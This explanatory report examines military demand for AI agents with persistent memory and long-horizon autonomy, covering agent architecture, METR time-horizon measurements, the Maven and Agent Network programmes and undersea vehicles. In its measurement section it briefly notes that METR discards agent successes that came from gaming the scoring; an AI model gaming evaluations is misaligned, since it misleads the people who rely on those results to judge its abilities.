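# Military demand for AI agents with lasting memory and long-horizon autonomy, and what it means for safety

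## What are persistent memory and long-horizon autonomy?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model (a program trained to continue text, which now also handles code and images) pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and receiving the results of its actions. Persistent memory is information that an agent stores and reuses across sessions, tasks or operators. Long-horizon autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal through many dependent steps over a long period without human direction at each step. Companies have developed both mainly for software engineering and office work, but armed forces have uses for them too. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026), a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists intelligence analysis, planning, logistics and decision-making as military functions in which agents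 could play a growing part.

### One pass through an agent's loop

Suppose a supply officer gives an agent the goal of finding which of a battalion's trucks will miss their next service because of missing parts. The model first writes a plan to list the trucks, look up their service dates, and compare the parts each service needs with the parts in stock. It then outputs a tool call, which is short structured text that the surrounding software treats as a request to query the maintenance database. The software runs the query and adds the result, called the observation, to the text that the model reads next. If the result shows no service date for eleven trucks, the model might next query a different table or ask the officer. The loop repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the software reaches a limit on time or cost.

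*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this loop with five parts: a model π, a memory M, a set of tools T, a set of verifiers V and an environment E. At step t, the agent collects an observation o from the environment and retrieves relevant memories m from M. The model then proposes an action, drawn from the distribution π(· | o, m). Before the action runs, the verifiers check it, for instance that the tool call is well formed and within the agent's permissions. Running the action changes the environment and updates the memory, so step t+1 starts with a different E and M. Something the agent stored on Monday can therefore change how the same model responds to the same observation on Tuesday.

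People often use "the AI" to mean the model, the agent or the deployed system. The model is a file of numbers, called weights. On its own, it turns text into more text and keeps nothing between calls. Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop, and the two together make the agent. The deployed system includes the agent, the databases it may query, the accounts and permissions it holds, the hardware and network links, and the people who supervise it.

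Xu argues that gains in capability increasingly come from the design of the system around the model, and that evaluators should therefore test the whole system. Tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, give some evidence of how much the software around the model matters on its own. METR compared five models in its old and new testing frameworks, and two scored significantly higher in the old one, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). For one of these, OpenAI's o3, the length of task it could complete half the time was 94 minutes in the old framework and 78 in the new. The effect is modest, but both frameworks were general-purpose. Letting an agent place orders when it could previously only read stock levels is a bigger change, and it also leaves the model unchanged.

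### Where the memory sits

The most immediate form of memory is the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. It holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of recent tool calls. Its contents do not survive a restart unless the scaffolding saved a transcript and reloads it. A person with access to the logs can read all of it, and can delete or change any part by altering what the scaffolding sends on the next call. A long job produces more text than the window holds, and each further step takes more computation as the window fills.

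So when the context window is nearly full, the scaffolding prompts the model to summarise its earlier work in a page or so, then replaces that work with the summary. If the scaffolding saves the summary to a file, it survives a restart, and because it is ordinary text, anyone with access can read, correct or delete it. But readers can't tell from the summary alone what the model left out. A short condition attached to an order, such as "not before the bridge reopens", is easily lost, and even if it survives the first summary, it may be dropped when that summary is itself summarised. The full log may still exist on disk, but the agent no longer works from it.

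External stores get round the size limit by keeping information in a database or a set of files outside the model. The scaffolding searches the store when needed, so that only a few relevant items enter the context window at each step. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory*, built a tree-shaped store for long conversations. Each utterance is a leaf, and each node higher up covers an unbroken stretch of the conversation. A language model writes a summary for every node. A new utterance joins at the right-hand edge of the tree, and the system rewrites only the summaries on the path from there to the top. When a question arrives, the system scores every summary for relevance, passes part of each score up or down the tree to related nodes, and gives the model the ten best pieces of evidence. Across three sets of test conversations and two language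 models, this raised accuracy by nearly 20% over trees that ignore the order of events and over other strong memory systems. An agent's answers thus depend on both the contents of its store and how someone chose to index and search it.

An external store survives a restart and can survive a change of model, since a newer model can read its predecessor's notes. People can read and edit the entries, although searches often run on lists of numbers computed from the text that people can't interpret. Deleting an entry may not remove all of its content. In a tree like the one Liu and colleagues built, the content of an utterance can also end up in the summary of every node above it, so deleting the leaf leaves traces until someone regenerates those summaries.

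The remaining kind of memory is learning that changes the model's weights. Xu describes the usual cycle: engineers log an agent's full runs, look for failures, and may then train the model further on corrected versions. What the model learns this way survives any restart and is included in every copy of the weights. Nobody can tell from inspecting the weights what a particular run contributed. Researchers can alter individual facts in the weights, but the side effects are hard to predict, and the dependable remedy is to return to an earlier version and retrain it without the data responsible. Developers usually do this kind of training in batches. Rickli and Knappe describe an agent as having a learning module that adapts continuously to rewards and penalties, but in many agents built on language models, what looks like learning on the job is a growing store of text kept separately from an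 unchanged model.

For anyone supervising an agent, the most important distinction is whether its memory is stored as text or in weights. An officer who takes over an agent can, with patience, read its notes.

### Memory without autonomy, and autonomy without memory

A headquarters could give its staff an assistant that has access to two years of correspondence in an external store but can only answer questions. This assistant would have a lot of memory but almost no autonomy. It might give a wrong answer based on an outdated entry, or show one officer something meant for another, but its answers would have no further effect until a person acted on them.

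METR's own tests show the reverse, autonomy without lasting memory. An agent attempts each task six separate times, with no help from people along the way. It may do what would take a software engineer a day and carry nothing over to the next attempt. Weapons have had a cruder version of this for decades. A loitering munition that circles an area and dives on any radar matching its list needs no human direction once it is in the air, and keeps nothing from one flight for the next. Rickli and Knappe would call such a weapon autonomous but hardly "agentic". They define autonomy as "the power to act and make decisions independently" and agency as the capacity to reach goals adaptably, in complex surroundings, with little supervision. They also point out that people still set the broad goals of present-day agents, so the autonomy at issue here is over the steps toward those goals.

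Long tasks usually require both persistent memory and long-horizon autonomy because their steps depend on each other. METR's model of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. In a long task, later steps need the results of earlier ones, and over days or weeks those results will not all fit in a context window. Sometimes the agent can recover them from its environment. For example, an agent that restarts halfway through writing a program can look at the half-written program. But failed attempts and the reasons for decisions often leave no trace there, so an agent without notes may repeat an approach that has already failed.

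The distinction also matters for work that simply continues for a long time. An agent that watches a harbour camera for six months and reports each new ship is repeating a short task, and could manage with little memory. If it has to work out whether the pattern of arrivals over those months points to an invasion, the task is long in METR's sense.

### Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

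The usual measure of long-horizon autonomy is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, most often 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon measures difficulty, so a 12-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for 12 hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

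METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its estimates, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times it uses expert guesses or the times from quality checks. It then runs the agent, discards successes that came from gaming the scoring, and fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form, with t for the human time and h for the 50% horizon, the probability of success is

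p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and a sixteenth of h if β is 0.5. For 99% success and a β of 1 the divisor is 99, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon would be that reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes. (The seven minutes is arithmetic on an assumed slope. METR publishes no 99% figure, because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.) For military work in which one failure can kill someone, the high-reliability end of the curve matters more than the headline number.

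A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks that are close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table gives METR's January 2026 estimates for five models and the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that METR's Ajeya Cotra discussed in March 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking that estimate literally.

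| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | METR |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | Cotra |

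GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR moved from its first set of tasks to its second, though the model had not changed. The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR was running out of hard tasks. Of the 228 tasks in its suite, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

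The trend is more certain than any single entry in the table. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161 days), and every 89 days since 2024. Had growth continued from Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, the best models would have a horizon of between 55 and 115 hours in early December. That range is extrapolated from a very uncertain starting point, but models have clearly improved since the last row of the table.

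*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous outside re-analysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In a note on its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. The estimates differ because, in METR's formula, a few failures on trivially easy tasks flatten the fitted slope β, which pushes the two horizons apart.

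The same proportional increase in task length can also require different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

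A larger doubt is whether the measure applies to other kinds of work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares the agent with someone like a new hire who has no background on the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different absolute horizons. The results therefore apply fairly directly to military cyber operations, but only by analogy to logistics or intelligence analysis. No task in the suite behind the table is longer than 30 hours, so the suite doesn't test work that takes weeks or months.

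METR began to fill the gap in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

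Tests on everyday work suggest the same. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six current models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. He compares a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026 with a figure of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's real work, which is 133 times shorter. The ratio is uncertain because METR never measured the 26.7 hours, which Naam takes from a reconstruction based on a different index. When he compares like models with like, the gap shrinks to 33 times. Staff also give agents tasks that are vague or perhaps impossible, which test designers remove. Even with a generous allowance for these problems,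 a horizon from METR's suite looks like a poor guide to how long a task an agent can finish reliably in an office, and a wartime headquarters is messier than an office.

### Some military terms

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority over forces, together with the people, procedures and systems that carry it out. Much of it is paperwork, such as orders, situation reports, fuel requests, and plans with their annexes. An agent can do a good deal of this work without operating a weapon.

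The kill chain is the sequence from finding and identifying a target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces commonly divide it into six steps: find, fix (establish exactly where something is), track, target, engage and assess. An agent that sorts drone footage or drafts a list of targets takes part in the kill chain even if a pilot fires every missile.

People can control such an agent in two basic ways. When a person is "in the loop", the agent must wait for approval before each action of a given kind. When a person is "on the loop", they watch the agent work, and its actions go ahead unless they step in. In Xu's scheme, the verification step either waits for a human answer or lets the action through. One agent can combine both arrangements. Xu describes systems that run low-risk steps, such as read-only queries, with few checks but hold irreversible ones for extra verification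 or human confirmation.

The choice matters most in what soldiers call a contested environment, where an enemy can jam, cut or deceive communications and sensors. If the link fails, an agent that needs approval halts at the next step that requires it, and its work for the unit stops. An agent whose supervisor can only intervene keeps going, and the supervisor can't stop it until the link returns.

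## Why would a military headquarters want an agent that remembers?

A headquarters is an easy place to start using agents, because its communications usually work and it has people on hand to check the results. Scale AI, a company that sells agent software to the US military, advises that connected headquarters can realistically use richer agent workflows now, while units with poor links need narrower tools. Staff work also depends on remembering a great deal. But US officials have mostly asked for speed and rarely mention memory, so much of the case for agents that remember is an inference from the work staffs do.

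### More data than analysts can read

In 2017, intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* that Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave to a House subcommittee. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who worked on the problem for the Pentagon, estimated that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

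A military headquarters mostly needs an agent to read quickly, which it can do without memory. Memory becomes useful when the question is about change. Suppose an analyst asks on a Thursday whether an enemy fuel depot is unusually busy. Someone would have to give an agent without memory the counts for earlier weeks, explain that the Monday peak is a regular civilian delivery, and add that last week's alarm came from two sensors counting the same convoy. An agent that had worked on the depot all month could have this in its notes, and could infer that forty trucks are unusual for a Thursday but normal for a Monday.

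Memory also matters when a commander needs to look for something new. Older software raises an alert only under conditions that someone coded in advance. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) imagines a commander who announces that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks. An agent built on a language model could search all the sensor data for traces of the hostage, such as a little blue in images from three cameras that matches the hostage's clothes. Stored observations would let it extend the search to the hours before anyone knew there might be a hostage.

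### What leaves when officers leave

A watch officer hands over to the next shift with a log and a short briefing. The log records what happened but often omits what the officer learned in passing, for instance that one radar produces false tracks in heavy rain, or that a neighbouring unit's reports run two hours late. US officers also typically move to a new post every two or three years. After each handover, someone has to tell an agent without memory these things again, and the newcomer may not know them. An agent with memory that had worked both shifts could have noted the radar problem, or could work it out from repeated false alarms on wet nights.

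Davidovic similarly suggests that an agent could remember which sensors to trust in which surroundings. It could also recall that tree shade changed the apparent colour of a certain enemy vehicle last time, and send a different sensor to confirm what it is looking at.

The link to staff turnover is an inference. Stanley testified about tired analysts and disconnected screens but never mentioned turnover. The closest official evidence is about whole organisations. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's effort to connect its command systems. It found duplicated work and "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned", according to CSIS. An agent's notes would help with these problems only if other units could read them.

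Software can also make up for missing expertise without remembering anything. An article in Small Wars Journal describes an exercise in which a division practised a river crossing and a single officer played the corps headquarters above it. The officer came from the Medical Service and had little experience of targeting or planning intelligence collection. An AI platform called Vantage AIP supplied the information that the division's staff kept requesting. The article credits two ontologies for this, which are structured descriptions of the things a system deals with and how they relate.

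### Plans that change for weeks

Military plans take a long time to write and go out of date quickly. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) says that a plan for a whole theatre of war can take up to two years, and that even small adjustments take months. In the war in Ukraine, for example, small first-person-view drones spread faster than planners could take them into account. Staffs can test a plan in simulation, but the models need specialists and can take days to run, so testing is often the first step they drop in a crisis.

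Long wars add to the problem. Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars last (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He wanted supply data going back to procurement to help the department prepare for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days.

A campaign plan is a long task in METR's sense, because each choice depends on earlier ones. Say a staff picks a northern port because the southern one has no cranes for heavy vehicles, and then places its fuel depots and air defences to suit. Three weeks later, engineers install cranes in the south. If an agent starts fresh and sees only that the plan names the northern port, someone has to tell it why the staff chose that port and which other parts of the plan followed from the choice. An agent with a record of the reasoning could connect the new cranes to the old decision and suggest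 reopening it. It could also avoid repeatedly proposing a third port that the commander has already turned down.

In a research topic listed on the contracts site HigherGov, the US Navy complains that generative AI used in operational planning "must start all over again" when unforeseen events overturn the tactics in use. It asks for agents that learn in real time. Such an agent must at least keep what it has just learned, but it could still start the next operation with no memory of the last one.

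### A quiet sector and a remembered ambush

Davidovic's main example of memory at work is an agent that helps manage a battle. New radar data arrives from a sector that had a low threat rating six hours earlier. The agent recalls that a similar pattern came before an ambush in an earlier engagement and raises its estimate of the threat. Davidovic calls this "dynamic memory". In her view, it goes beyond logging data because the agent uses past observations and decisions to make a new inference.

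In the loop Xu describes, the radar data is the observation, and the agent has to retrieve two memories, the recent rating and the old ambush. Without them, the model has only a radar pattern that may mean little by itself. An officer could supply both facts, but only if they knew about the ambush and noticed the resemblance. Retrieval is also difficult, because the search has to match the new pattern to the old one even if nobody marked the old one as a warning sign at the time.

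Davidovic doesn't discuss how far the estimate should rise. By Bayes' rule,

P(ambush | pattern) = P(pattern | ambush) × P(ambush) / P(pattern)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an ambush in a quiet sector on a given night is 2%, and that the pattern comes before 60% of ambushes. If it also appears on 5% of nights without an ambush, seeing it raises the chance to about 20%. If it appears on 30% of those nights, perhaps because farmers move their vehicles at the same hour, the chance rises only to about 4%. An agent that remembers only one ambush cannot tell these two situations apart. It also needs to remember the nights when the pattern appeared and nothing happened, which a summary is likely to leave out. Without them, the agent would raise false alarms and give plausible explanations for each.

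The example is hypothetical. Davidovic, who argues against using such agents in the kill chain, writes that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed. She models the agent on the defence company Anduril's Lattice, a battle-management platform that combines sensor feeds into one picture, but finds no public evidence that Lattice has a language-model agent at its core.

### Maven and Agent Network

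The most widely used system of this general kind is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon initiative to bring AI to the armed forces. Built by the data company Palantir, it shows intelligence, the positions of friendly forces and possible targets on a single map. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and people review the labels. As CSIS explains, a user can then select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike, and watch the result. The Pentagon's AI chief estimated that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

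Palantir later added tools built on language models. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio offers assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. A long record is useful for that kind of work. But an assistant that only searches records kept by others doesn't have persistent memory, meaning information it stores for itself, and CSIS doesn't report that Maven's assistants keep notes between sessions.

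Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to a senior official at the conference Harper covered, who linked the growth to the war with Iran. By March all the combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that direct US operations, were already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make it a program of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget. Wider licensing for the Marines took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

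Agent Network is closer to the agents Davidovic describes. The Department of War (2026), as the US administration has called the Department of Defense since 2025, named it in its January AI strategy as a project to develop agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The project launched in June. According to the department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. Stanley's office leads the work with the Pacific, Southern and European Commands, and the contractors are Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But the agents search and draft on their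 own, so they help determine which options a commander sees.

The announcement doesn't mention memory. An agent that scans continuously needs a record of what it has already reported, or it will report the same convoy every few minutes, but a list of recent alerts would be enough. No public information shows whether Agent Network's agents retain anything from one week to the next.

Simpler agents are far more numerous. By May 2026, users of GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, had deployed more than 60,000 of them. Stanley's examples are agents that search federal law or answer questions about the law of armed conflict, and neither job requires remembering the last user. Even so, one defence intelligence official said in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

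### What the military has asked companies for

Requests to industry are more specific than strategies and press releases. In June 2026, Army intelligence and the Army Research Laboratory surveyed the market for agent platforms that could run on classified networks. UA-ARC, a University of Arizona research corporation, ran the request for the Army. *Request for Information (RFI): Agentic AI Platforms for Army Intelligence* includes questions about searching the organisation's records, restricting access by classification, and logging what agents do. Another question is about how the platform synchronises "agent state", roughly the record of an agent's progress through its work, when a user who has been offline reconnects. This is the closest the request comes to persistent memory, and a vendor could satisfy it by saving and copying a transcript. The request has no questions about agents that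 learn from one task to the next.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* describes an earlier request for a military intelligence tool with "temporary memory" into which users can upload documents.

US Special Operations Command wrote in its request for agentic AI that in some cases, such as firing weapons, "online learning is not allowed since it may lead to undesired behavior" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025). Online learning usually means a system adjusts itself while in use. The rule's effect depends on whether the command also counts an agent's growing file of notes as learning.

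The clearest request for lasting memory comes from a seller, Scale AI. It wants engineers to build "memory systems" that let an agent work as a "persistent, goal-oriented entity", keeping its state through long operations and recovering after interruptions. It also wants standard routines for managing that memory, so the agent's instructions don't drift over time.

### The case for "agentic warfare"

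*Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, 2025) made an earlier version of Scale AI's argument. Dan Tadross and Matthew Strohmeyer are executives at Scale AI and disclose a commercial interest. Benjamin Jensen teaches at Marine Corps University and directs a research group at CSIS. The three argue that the speed of a war now depends on how fast staffs can process information, and that staffs still work much as Napoleon's did. Agents, which they describe as collaborating models "with extended memories", could do that processing in seconds. The agents would work on war plans overnight and have recommended changes ready for the staff in the morning. In their view, the side that adopts such agents first would gain an overwhelming advantage.

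The argument is weakest in assuming that faster plans are at least as good. The article opens with a scene in which a logistics agent notices that the prices of iron, copper and coal resemble those before Japan's attack on Port Arthur in 1904, and planning agents start work in response. The inference has the same structure as Davidovic's ambush, but the base-rate problem is worse because commodity prices move all the time and very few of those movements come before a surprise attack. The agent is also using a different kind of memory, historical records that any newly started agent could search.

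Scale AI is more careful about "living plans", which would take in live sensor data and revise themselves as events unfold. It calls them "not yet a capability". Thunderforge, the planning prototype it is building for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, has a narrower purpose. Planners ask for a simulation in plain language, and agents run the models and report the results. By January 2026, Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were testing it.

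Support for the idea isn't confined to vendors. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends serious consideration of agents in a "parallel planning construct".

### Trials of speed and quality

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. The comparison is between an exercise and a war twenty years earlier, and it covers only targeting, which is one part of planning. Maven's gains at that time also came largely from computer vision and from putting the data in one place. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credits language models with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed. According to Stanley's testimony, the time to coordinate targeting at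 Central Command fell from weeks to hours. None of these figures isolates the effect of an agent's memory.

Jensen's group at CSIS studied planning more directly. Jensen's American University article, *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, describes how the group compared ways of organising a staff around AI agents in three scenarios for a Chinese campaign against Taiwan (a blockade, a missile bombardment and an invasion). The "Adaptive Staff Model" did best in all three. In this model, people and agents keep revising a plan that is never complete, drawing on doctrine, history and current data. The full report, CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, describes AI as cutting decision times from days to minutes. But Jensen's article gives no scores, and comparing staff designs can't show whether agents plan better when they remember earlier revisions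 than when they only read the previous plan.

Only one trial bears directly on memory, an experiment at the US Army War College with officers from the theatre army staff at US Army Northern Command. Military Strategy Magazine reports that the language models lacked "reliable long-term memory beyond context windows", as well as valid calculation and real geospatial reasoning. The finding supports the advocates in one respect, since staff work required memory that the models didn't have. It also suggests, as the article concludes, that a language model alone is a poor planner.

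Defense One reports a theoretical explanation for the trouble with calculation from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A model does a limited amount of computation for each small piece of text it produces, so some tasks are too complex for it to get right. Scaffolding can ease both problems. An external store like the one Liu and colleagues built supplies memory, and an agent can pass calculations to other software, as Thunderforge's agents do with simulations. The War College result is therefore a better guide to models working alone than to well-designed agents.

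### What a database could do instead

Another article in Small Wars Journal argues that many military products sold as AI are little more than document search or "static dashboards wrapped in the language of autonomy", and warns that they could put commanders off better systems. But document search and dashboards might meet much of the need.

For the fuel depot, a table of daily counts with a column for corrections would be enough. For the port decision, the staff could keep a register of each choice, the reason for it, and what depends on it. For the ambush, a database of radar tracks and later attacks is better than an agent's recollections because it includes nights without an attack. A new agent could start each night with access to these records, compare the plan with the day's reports, write its recommendations and shut down. It would need no memory of its own, and no task would last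 longer than a night. An officer who found a mistake would have one entry to correct.

Shared records also make it easier to change models. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language tools until a dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to require its removal. A replacement model can use a decision register immediately, but it can't use what the previous model learned if that learning is stored only in the previous model's weights.

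The database contains only what people record. Tired officers skip log entries, and the officer who knows how the radar behaves in heavy rain may never think to write it down. An agent could note such things during its tasks, with little extra work for the staff. The need will grow if agents take over more of the planning, because the reasons for a choice will be lost when the agent's run ends unless it saves them. It could save them in the staff's register, marked as the agent's and open to correction. The headquarters would then have to decide whether an officer must check an agent's entry before the next agent relies on it.

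## Why would forces out of contact want an agent that plans for itself?

At a headquarters, an officer who notices an agent's mistake can correct it within minutes, but forces in the field often can't. An enemy may be jamming the link, or the link may be too slow to get an answer in time. Sometimes the link works, but using it would reveal the sender's position.

A machine that can't ask for instructions can follow a script written before it left, or it can plan for itself. A script can have many branches, such as turning back if the battery falls below 30%, but it fails when something happens that nobody wrote a branch for. The second reason militaries want agents is the hope that a language model could deal with such events on the spot.

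### What it costs to wait for orders

Suppose that events outside the script happen at random, λ times a day on average, and that the machine reaches its operators every T days. The chance of at least one such event before the next contact is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

If such events happen once a month on average (an invented figure), the chance of at least one between contacts is 3% with daily contact, 28% with contact every ten days, and 86% with contact every sixty days.

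The length of the mission matters too. A mission of L days has roughly λL such events. If the machine stops each time until the next contact, it waits T/2 days on average, so it loses about λLT/2 days, as long as that is a small part of the mission. With one event a month and daily contact, a two-day mission loses less than an hour. An 80-day mission with contact every ten days loses about 13 days. Some events don't allow waiting. For example, a vehicle with a broken rudder may drift onto rocks before the next contact.

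Conventional software can plan on board without a language model. For example, it can find a new route around an obstacle if engineers have described that kind of problem in advance. Language models are attractive for problems the engineers didn't anticipate.

### Vehicles under the sea

Radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so submerged vehicles communicate mainly by sound. Acoustic links typically carry less than 10 kilobits per second, with long delays (Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *NemeSys*). *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) describes a group of research vehicles with far slower modems that send 30 bytes every four seconds. At that rate, a message of 2,000 characters takes about four and a half minutes, and a one-megabyte photograph takes 37 hours. So far, the operator can send these vehicles only an abort command during a mission.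 A faster link requires an antenna above the surface, where enemy radar may detect it.

The US military wants vehicles that can spend a long time in these conditions. In 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform (CAMP). The vehicle should travel more than 1,000 nautical miles, dive below 200 metres, work without GPS and spend as little time as possible at the surface, according to the requirements reprinted in Soldier Systems' *Defense Innovation Unit Releases Solicitation for Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform*. A Congressional Research Service report cited in DefenseScoop's *DIU soliciting industry for supersized underwater drones* gives a range of up to 6,500 nautical miles for Boeing's Echo Voyager, the model for the Navy's larger Orca.

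These official figures are distances, but they allow a rough estimate in days. The Pentagon chose Anduril for CAMP in March 2026. The company's press release, ASDNews' *DIU and US Navy Select Anduril for XL-AUV Program* (2026), reports that its undersea vehicles have travelled 42,355 km in 6,752 hours. These fleet totals don't show how long any one vehicle stayed out, but they imply an average speed of about 3.4 knots. At that speed, 1,000 nautical miles takes about 12 days and 6,500 takes about 80. Boeing's vehicle may well cruise faster or slower.

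The Navy's next large underwater vehicle could go longer between contacts. Orca is diesel-electric, so it must come up for air to run its engine, and it can use the radio while it is there. An all-electric vehicle would not need to come up for air. The Office of Naval Research asked for one in *Ocean Explorer (OEX) Large Underwater Vehicle Demonstrator*, a solicitation for an "ultra-large" vehicle that can make long missions without refuelling. The public summary gives no mission length in days, but it lists two-way communication while submerged and fault-tolerant autonomy software among the main challenges.

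Abdullah and colleagues write that today's undersea vehicles generally carry out static, pre-programmed missions. CAMP's autonomy requirements are navigation, guidance and collision avoidance, and the vehicle must also accept remote operation. Those capabilities are enough to map a stretch of seabed or leave a payload at known coordinates, but they are less suited to surveillance, which is also on CAMP's list of missions. If the ships a vehicle was sent to count in a strait moved to another channel on day 30, a simple script would keep the vehicle where it was. Neither programme's published description mentions language models, so the demand for agents here is an inference from the missions.

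Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, let a language model replan a route. The team, from a ship-design institute in Wuhan, sent a vehicle with its lower rudder removed across a lake on a course with turns too tight for it. Once the vehicle had strayed more than three metres from its path for five readings in a row, the software passed the problem to the model. The model proposed a turning radius of 12 metres instead of 4, at half the speed. A separate program checked that the new route kept clear of the shore, stayed within the speed limits and had no turns tighter than the damaged vehicle's minimum radius of about 10 metres. The vehicle received the new route and finished its mission.

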